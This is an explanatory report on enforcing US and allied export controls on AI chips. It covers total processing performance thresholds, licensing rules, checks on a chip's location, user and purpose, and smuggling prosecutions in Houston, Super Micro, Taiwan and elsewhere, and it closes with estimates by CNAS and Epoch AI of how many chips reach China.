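# How governments check for illegal use of AI computing power: chip smuggling, rented computing and biosecurity screening

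## What a government would need to confirm about AI chips

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that developers need in large numbers to train and run the most capable AI models. Later measures also cover some of the people who rent these chips remotely. In a few fields, especially dangerous biology, governments also restrict what people may do with the results of a computation. To enforce any of these rules, officials have to establish facts about machines that others own, often in another country. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that exporters and US officials had "no reliable means" of knowing who held AI chips after export.

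### Chips, servers and data centers

An AI chip is extremely fast at multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, which it does in thousands of small circuits at once. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual unit of comparison. These chips are rarely used alone. A typical server is a metal cabinet that holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. It weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws roughly ten kilowatts. A data center is a building that houses servers, sometimes tens of thousands, and supplies their electricity, cooling and network connections. The owner may use the servers or rent them out by the hour to customers, who send data and instructions over the internet and may never see the building.

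Training produces a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve the model's outputs. Training a leading model keeps thousands of chips in constant communication for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes little computation, so an operator can spread inference over many sites. The same chip can do both jobs, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a running rack whether it is doing training or inference.

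Chips are easier to monitor than trained models, data or algorithms, which can be copied abroad without leaving a customs record. Chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for monitoring hardware because outsiders can detect the large clusters that frontier development needs, suppliers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Examining the software is a poor substitute for now, because the Board judges current methods for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate as proof to another party. The Board also acknowledges that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to evade any check that depends on tracing shipments or locating chips.

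### Total processing performance

US officials sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, defines it by a short formula, printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

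TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the calculation should use the chip's speed on dense matrices (ordinary tables of numbers, with no shortcuts for zeros) and, if speed varies with bit length, whichever bit length gives the highest result.

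Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on dense 16-bit numbers. That figure already contains the doubling, so MacTOPS is about 495, and the sum is

2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the answer is the same. The word "dense" matters because Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for matrices in which the chip can skip certain zeros, and using those speeds would give about 31,700.

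BIS's main threshold for data-center chips is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits) is at least 5.92. According to CSET, officials added this second test because they feared Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in greater quantity. TPP can be added up across chips and machines, so a server with eight H100s has a total of about 127,000. The latest US rule on rented computing sets a limit of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s. TechCrunch estimated about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

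TPP measures a chip's potential speed, so a chip in a sealed crate has the same TPP as one in constant use. Regulators measure the amount of work done in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. One H100 running at its 16-bit peak for a full day would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Licences, and four years of changing rules

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export, for a re-export from one foreign country to another, or for a transfer within a country. Officials review applications under a published policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case" review, in which officials weigh the facts. Both the destination and the recipient's ownership affect the decision. In CSET's examples from 2023, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one to send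 the same chip to a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first of these chip controls, aimed at China and Macau, on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded, legally, with chips for the Chinese market whose connections to other chips were slow enough to fall outside the limits. In response, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with tests of TPP and density in October 2023, and it extended the controls to 43 more countries. From November 17, 2023, it also required licences for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration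 published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200, and of comparable or weaker chips, to China case by case instead of presuming denial. Another rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, required licences for large-scale rental to Chinese and other restricted companies, and added licence requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

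The conditions of the H200 decision show how much a licence depends on declarations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese recipient must screen its own remote customers, and the applicant must list those from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. The laboratory can establish what the chip is, but once the chip has landed, most of the remaining assurances come from the buyer, and BIS says only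 that it will confirm them by "any methods it deems appropriate".

An American exporter can get case-by-case review for H200 chips going to a company in Shanghai, but the same chips going to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

### "Rogue states" and the legal lists

Discussions of illicit computing often mention "rogue states", a political label with no fixed membership. American officials popularized it in the 1990s for governments they accused of seeking weapons of mass destruction or sponsoring terrorism, such as those of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. A prosecutor cannot charge anyone with selling to a rogue state, because export law relies on written lists.

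The most important list for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them as of November 2026, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, as well as less obvious members such as Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. US rules count Hong Kong as part of China and treat Macau like a member of the group, although it formally isn't one. Membership also changes over time. CSET placed Cyprus in the group in 2023, but it is not on Katten's list. A separate register, the Entity List, names companies and organisations that need special licences whatever their country.

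The difference matters when judging how well enforcement works. Most chip-smuggling prosecutions concern China, which American officials usually describe as a competitor or adversary and seldom as a rogue state. China also has large AI companies with the money to buy or rent chips by the thousand. It is therefore hard to infer from smuggling to China whether a country like North Korea could obtain a useful number of chips, or would need to.

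### Location, user and purpose

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. The guide divides the task by what officials need to know: where a chip is (end-location verification), who acquires it or has access to its computing power (end-user verification), and what that person does with it (end-use verification).

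Officials need all of this because confirming a chip's location doesn't show whether its use is legal. Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s to a Malaysian data-center company, with every licence in order, and the company installs it in a hall in Johor beside 199 identical ones. An inspector reads the serial numbers and finds every chip at the location listed in the paperwork. But the inspection doesn't cover the tenant renting the whole hall, a firm registered in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Since November 2026, the operator has needed a US licence to supply that much computing to such a customer, and it does not have one.

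The tenant could instead be a Malaysian engineering firm whose owners are Malaysian, as a thorough search of company records would confirm. The firm might tell the operator that it models oil reservoirs while actually running simulations for an Iranian missile programme, an end use that US export rules bar without a licence. The inspector's report and the ownership check would both still be correct, because the violation would lie entirely in what the firm was computing.

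Confirming who the customer is and what they run does not confirm where the licensed chips are. A hospital group may really be the customer and really be analysing scans, while the operator has secretly sold the licensed server to a broker and serves the hospital from other machines. Answers also go out of date, so an inspection in March is weak evidence about June. Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out that under the November 2026 rule, a later switch to a restricted customer can require a licence, even if whoever now holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

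Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a case close to that of the Shenzhen tenant, in which a Chinese company's engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centers equipped with American-made chips, to develop models there and take them home. If the account is right, the chips never moved, and a perfect location check would have found nothing wrong. Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule would not have applied either, since it covers chips that leave or pass through the country.

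Avellar proposes checks of differing strength for location, user and purpose. A chip's location can be checked through site visits, live video tours and measurements of signal delay between the chip and a trusted server. To check the user, exporters can search ownership records before a sale, though this does not work as continuing surveillance. To check the purpose, Avellar proposes comparing the declared use with the customer's known line of business. This would expose a furniture importer that claims to forecast weather, but the engineering firm in Johor would pass. Avellar considers a check worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even when a determined buyer can still get past it. This modest standard suits BIS, which by Avellar's account was struggling as of July 2026 to carry out even its existing checks on a small budget and outdated technology.

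### What exactly is illegal

The simplest offence is to export a controlled chip, re-export it from a third country or transfer it within one, without the licence required for the destination or recipient. Because the chip has moved or changed hands, investigators can look for invoices, customs declarations, serial numbers and messages between buyer and broker.

Unlicensed remote access requires no movement of goods, and for years most of it was lawful. BIS had advised that a company supplying computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the service fell outside the export regulations. CSET pointed out that the October 2023 controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips for their foreign subsidiaries but still let them rent the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance"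 for restricted buyers. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of it, since BIS itself had supported a bill, still not law, to grant such powers. The evidence available to investigators now consists of rental contracts, accounts and chains of ownership.

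Rules about what chips are used for are harder to apply, because they depend on a model's purpose and what the parties knew, neither of which can be determined from a chip's serial number. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for customers from China or another arms-embargoed country is a "red flag", a sign that the exporter should ask whether the work could serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that a foreign company that trains a model for such customers risks being added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses.

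Few laws forbid a computation itself. Laws generally restrict the export, the customer or the intended use, and chips perform the same multiplications whether a model will recommend films or pick targets. Laws that specify an amount of computing tend to impose duties on those who use it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify regulators and assess risks, but it doesn't forbid the training. Even a complete record of a server's calculations would therefore rarely show whether anyone had broken the law. In biology, the useful evidence may appear only after the computing is over. A customer can design a dangerous genetic sequence on a lawfully rented server, and the first outsider able to notice may be the company that receives the order for the DNA.

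## Three smuggling prosecutions: Houston, Super Micro and Taiwan

Since late 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have made public a series of criminal cases over smuggled AI chips. By November 2026, the American cases brought under the Trump administration involved 17 defendants in six investigations, and goods allegedly worth billions of dollars. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave that count in a joint statement about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

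All 17 people have been accused, but their cases are at very different stages. An indictment, or the criminal complaint that often comes before it, sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, but a defendant who pleads guilty admits only his own offence, which doesn't prove the guilt of others charged with him. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the records of five American cases contain guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The most important admissions here are Alan Hao Hsu's in Houston and Ting-Wei Sun's in New York.

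### Houston: Operation Gatekeeper

Hsu, a naturalized US citizen, founded a company called Hao Global near Houston in 2014 and left it idle for ten years. In October 2024 it began buying Nvidia H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, according to court documents described in Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Its office was a vacant suite with a fake address. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips and had paid $53 million. The company received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

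The first order, worth $10.8 million, shows how the scheme worked. On November 12, 2024, Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips. He then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on November 25 and went on to Hong Kong. Nobody had applied for a licence. The US attorney in Houston told reporters that other false descriptions included "adapter modules" and "adapter cards", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

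Two paper checks should have stopped this, but both consisted of Hsu's own statements. He had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence, and he had declared what was in the boxes. To test the declaration, a customs officer would have had to open a box and recognize what was in it. BIS had no application to review, because an American company needs no export licence to buy chips in North Carolina. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, notes that even Chinese firms operating in the United States may buy the chips freely there.

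Hsu's written acknowledgement was probably more useful to the prosecutors than to anyone trying to prevent the export. Violating US export law is a crime only if the violation is wilful, and Hsu could hardly plead ignorance of a rule he had acknowledged in writing. The buyer was a clearer warning sign, since it had no trading history or real office and placed an eight-figure order. A know-your-customer check, in which a seller establishes who its customer is, could have turned up most of this. The Chinese money would have been harder for the supplier to see, because it went to Hao Global's accounts first. The Justice Department's announcement does not accuse the supplier of anything.

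Federal agents caught the network through physical enforcement. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. On May 12 an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and the next day federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment.

The charges against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, involve that warehouse. Prosecutors say that he and others obtained chips through straw buyers, who buy in their own name for someone else. These buyers allegedly told sellers that the chips would stay in the United States or go to countries that needed no licence. Workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and the export papers described generic computer parts, so an officer comparing the labels with the papers would have found no mismatch.

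Prosecutors have also charged Benlin Yuan, who heads the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, and agreed that the inspectors would be told not to mention China. He also allegedly discussed a cover story to persuade the authorities to release detained goods. The charges against both men are allegations. Both were in custody in January 2026, when the Department of Justice last updated its announcement.

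Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court unsealed the papers on December 8 and set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison. The US attorney called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The $160 million covers both completed and attempted exports. Covering Katy News reports that about $50 million worth of goods reached China and that officers stopped $160 million worth, but these figures can't both be right if $160 million was the total. The US attorney's estimate that officers kept about $100 million worth from leaving fits the other figures much better.

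The Wire China noted that on the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said Washington would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

### Super Micro: $2.5 billion of servers

Super Micro Computer, of San Jose, California, builds servers that use Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

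The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, and they went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes the intermediary as Thai and the recipient as Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers.

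News reports often confuse two figures in the case. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks alone, between late April and mid-May 2025. The department's announcement gives no total for everything diverted beyond "massive quantities".

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and of helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

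In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes's report on the indictment. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The next day, prosecutors say, Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. In its announcement, the department calls all this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded or what first prompted the investigation.

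Checking serial numbers failed in this case because the inspectors read them from stickers, and anyone with the right label can make a replica pass for a real server. Switching a machine on and reading the number stored in its electronics would have exposed a non-working dummy at once, but that is hard to do in a warehouse because a single server draws about ten kilowatts. Finding the servers in storage should also have raised more suspicion than it seems to have. If each server held the usual eight chips, the auditors had counted nearly 17,000 of the world's most sought-after processors, apparently sitting idle. Running them would have taken at least 21 megawatts, and an electricity supply of that size is much harder to fake than a lease.

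The three defendants are now in different positions:

| Defendant | Position in the latest reports (to December 1, 2026) |
|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty in autumn 2026; under home detention in New York; sentencing set for September 8, 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; released on a $5 million bond; due in court May 3, 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | At large; prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan |

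Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March indictment had charged him with three counts, none for obstruction. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. That could matter a great deal for Liaw, against whom nothing has yet been proved.

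The Washington Times (2026) suggested that the case might be hard to prosecute because the administration had since eased its policy on H200 sales to China. That change looks like a weak defence, because the new policy still requires a licence and came after the alleged shipments. The indictment also covers Nvidia's B200, which is far too powerful to qualify under the new policy.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the accused men had deceived the company, which cut ties with them. An independent review concluded in August 2026 that current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Because that finding covers only current management, it excludes Liaw, who was a senior manager until the charges.

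### Keelung: 130 servers sold, 74 shipped

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought the island's first known case over smuggled AI chips. Most reports give nine defendants, but Focus Taiwan's headline, *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), gives eight. The defendants include two senior Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, also surnamed Chang, whom prosecutors called the "central figure", as translated in China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, published in The Business Times as *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Unnamed people helped Bloomberg identify the companies, and Bloomberg had not independently confirmed the story, so what follows is the prosecutors' version.

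In February 2025, the owner and the general manager of a Taiwanese company called Flying Tiger set up a firm in Japan as a transit point. They got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers by "unidentified means". To show a plausible location for the servers, they then made it appear that Flying Tiger had leased enough space in a building belonging to the data-center operator Chief Telecom. A Super Micro sales director, a reseller and a Chief Telecom project manager helped them do this.

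Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary required an in-person audit for any sale of eight servers or more. So in September the Nvidia manager and one of the accused Super Micro employees visited Chief Telecom with colleagues who did not know of the plan, and hid from them that there was no adequate lease. The manager then told Nvidia's executives that someone had inspected the site and asked them to approve the order.

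Super Micro agreed to sell 130 servers with B300 chips and delivered them in three batches. Of these, 74 allegedly went to China. Forty went to one Chinese customer, some directly and some through Indonesia. A company called Long Wins exported the other 34 through Indonesia and Japan to a second Chinese buyer. Taiwanese authorities seized the remaining 56 before Flying Tiger could send them to Japan with false documents. At eight chips a server, about 590 chips allegedly reached China and about 450 were seized.

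The site visit failed partly because of who made it and partly because it took place before delivery. At that point, even an honest inspector could have confirmed only that Flying Tiger had space for the servers. An inspector who visited after delivery would have had to find 130 servers there. Customs records might also have helped. The first 40 servers left Taiwan under Flying Tiger's own name, although it had bought them on the understanding that they would stay at Chief Telecom. Anyone able to compare the export declarations with the terms of the sale could have seen the contradiction, but customs held the declarations and the seller held the terms.

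Prosecutors want a five-year sentence for the Nvidia manager, who is charged with forgery and breach of trust. The charges accuse him of deceiving others, including his employer. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing.

### Thailand, Tampa and Los Angeles

In a case made public in March 2026, one seller did notice that something was wrong. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) describes an order for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, which Tommy Shad English placed with a California company in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai buyer. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. Three months later, he transferred more than $20 million and asked the seller to copy two associates on emails about a compliance review. The seller replied that one associate's company was in China and that it was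 "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the email. Prosecutors say the certificate was false and have charged all three men with conspiracy.

In an indictment unsealed in November 2025, prosecutors in the Tampa case allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal, as a front to buy Nvidia chips. The group allegedly sent 400 A100s, an older model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), officers stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Thailand, used fake contracts and received $3.89 million from China.

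On October 1, 2026, agents near Los Angeles arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. The packing list correctly showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, but not the alleged onward shipment to China. Shipments to Malaysia needed no licence then, so an American customs officer would have had little reason to stop them. Prosecutors say that soon afterwards, an associate of Lui's who was involved in the diversion told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone to China.

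The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia would let officials question an order like this before it shipped, but they would still have to recognize a false buyer from the licence application.

### Salespeople as inspectors

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines, and to accept in-person inspections. According to GZERO Media, these checks often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell. The Keelung indictment shows the risk of this arrangement, because the manager who reported the completed inspection was also seeking approval for the order, and nobody without an interest in the sale had to confirm what he said.

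Super Micro had a separate compliance team, and it did stop shipments. If the indictment is right, the team's weakness was that a co-founder who sat on the board and was responsible for sales could get its decisions reversed.

Nvidia says its employees "have every incentive" to make sure customers comply. This is plausible for the company as a whole, since a criminal case or a loss of export privileges could cost it far more than one lost order. But a salesperson may gain from a large order this quarter, while any penalty would come years later and may well fall on someone else. The California seller that questioned English's emails shows that commercial staff can check customers, but it would be unwise to depend on them to do so.

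The companies have not agreed on who is responsible either. After the seizure in Taiwan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was rigorous in explaining the rules and Super Micro needed to improve. Super Micro replied that its policies matched those of companies like Nvidia and called for industry-wide solutions, according to The Business Times. FDD considers the affair a failure of self-policing and wants Congress to give BIS more money and staff. Government inspectors would have no financial interest in the sale, but the replicas were prepared for Commerce Department officials as well as company auditors, and an independent inspector who only reads labels can be fooled just as easily.

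### What is left of Nvidia's denials

For a long time Nvidia disputed that there was much smuggling to find. FDD quotes the company dismissing reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang argued that the servers were too big to smuggle. In November 2025, after the Tampa indictment, a company spokesman told Maruccia that the size and complexity of data centers made smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", and that Nvidia would not support or repair restricted products (*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025).

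Hsu's guilty plea, already filed under seal when the spokesman spoke, disproved the claim that there was no evidence. Sun's plea makes the claim even harder to defend. The argument about the machines' size was always weak, because Nvidia's lawful customers receive the same machines by ordinary freight. The alleged smugglers in Taiwan used forklifts and shipping containers, according to a New York Times report that GZERO Media cites.

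The point about support and repairs is more serious, but the prosecutions concern how servers reached China and provide almost no evidence of how well or how long they ran there. Chinese universities and research institutes kept buying restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, in purchases that GZERO describes as a matter of public record. This is some indirect evidence that the chips were usable without the manufacturer's help, since buyers would otherwise probably have lost interest.

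The scale of the trade is also still debatable. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in three weeks through one intermediary. If they prove this, it will be hard to call diversion marginal. Liaw denies the charges.

Nvidia has since changed its tone. When Taiwan detained its manager in July 2026, a spokesperson called smuggling "a nonstarter" and said the company sells mainly to well-known partners. According to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials had reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence by October. On November 30, Nvidia announced a new compliance post that will report to Huang and the board.

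## How many chips are smuggled, and who looks for them

Court cases show how some chips reached China, but not how many others got there unnoticed. Researchers have tried to estimate the total from indictments, news reports and online advertisements. Their figures are very uncertain, which makes it hard to judge how much of the smuggling BIS and prosecutors are catching.

### Early estimates

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), CNAS thought in late 2023 that chip smuggling was still fairly small but likely to grow. By June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, believed it had grown. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

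Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Brokers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and several brokers can advertise the same chips.

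### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, published the most detailed estimate so far in April 2026. The institute put the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

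Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from the chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from those reaching buyers. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation, account for almost nine-tenths of that total. The Megaspeed figure, about 50,000 chips, is the difference between the number the company reportedly imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Nobody has shown that these chips are in China, so Epoch's estimate includes anywhere from none to all of them. For Super Micro, it includes between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers.

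Epoch then discounts the total for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of what is reported is accurate, and scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling. There are no data on how much smuggling goes undiscovered, so Epoch assumes that about 25% is discovered, within a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

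This assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty. Taking the middle of Epoch's range for the two big cases reduces the list's total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and counting 80% of that leaves about 150,000. Total diversion is then 1.5 million if the listed cases are a tenth of it, 600,000 if they are a quarter, and only 190,000 if they are four-fifths. Epoch ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity, and got almost the same range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

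The second estimate starts from the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In the summer of 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for companies that import chips without a broker. The median estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

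Epoch averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, so a reporter's mistake about one of them would affect both estimates. The similarity to earlier estimates is also weaker support than it seems, because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, built its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its method for the black market from CNAS.

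Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the $3.2 billion difference is worth investigating but can't simply be added to the estimate.

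The chips identified in public documents add up to a tiny fraction of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

### What an H100-equivalent hides

Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on dense 8-bit numbers. Its figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 and an older A100 as about 0.3. The median of 660,000 H100-equivalents therefore corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, or some 58,000 servers if each holds eight.

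The unit also ignores memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion but warns against relying on operations per second alone. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with the rules for China but kept its fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering questions. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Epoch counts these as 220,000 H100-equivalents, at about $82,000 per equivalent. One broker on Epoch's list sold smuggled chips for about $51,500 apiece, so the H20s look overpriced if their memory is ignored.

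A chip that broke down in its first month counts as much as one that has run for two years. Epoch leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

### How much of this has reached court

Prosecutors usually give the value of the goods in dollars, so comparing their cases with Epoch's estimate requires a price per chip. Epoch's figures for Super Micro imply about $31,000 per chip, including a share of the server's cost.

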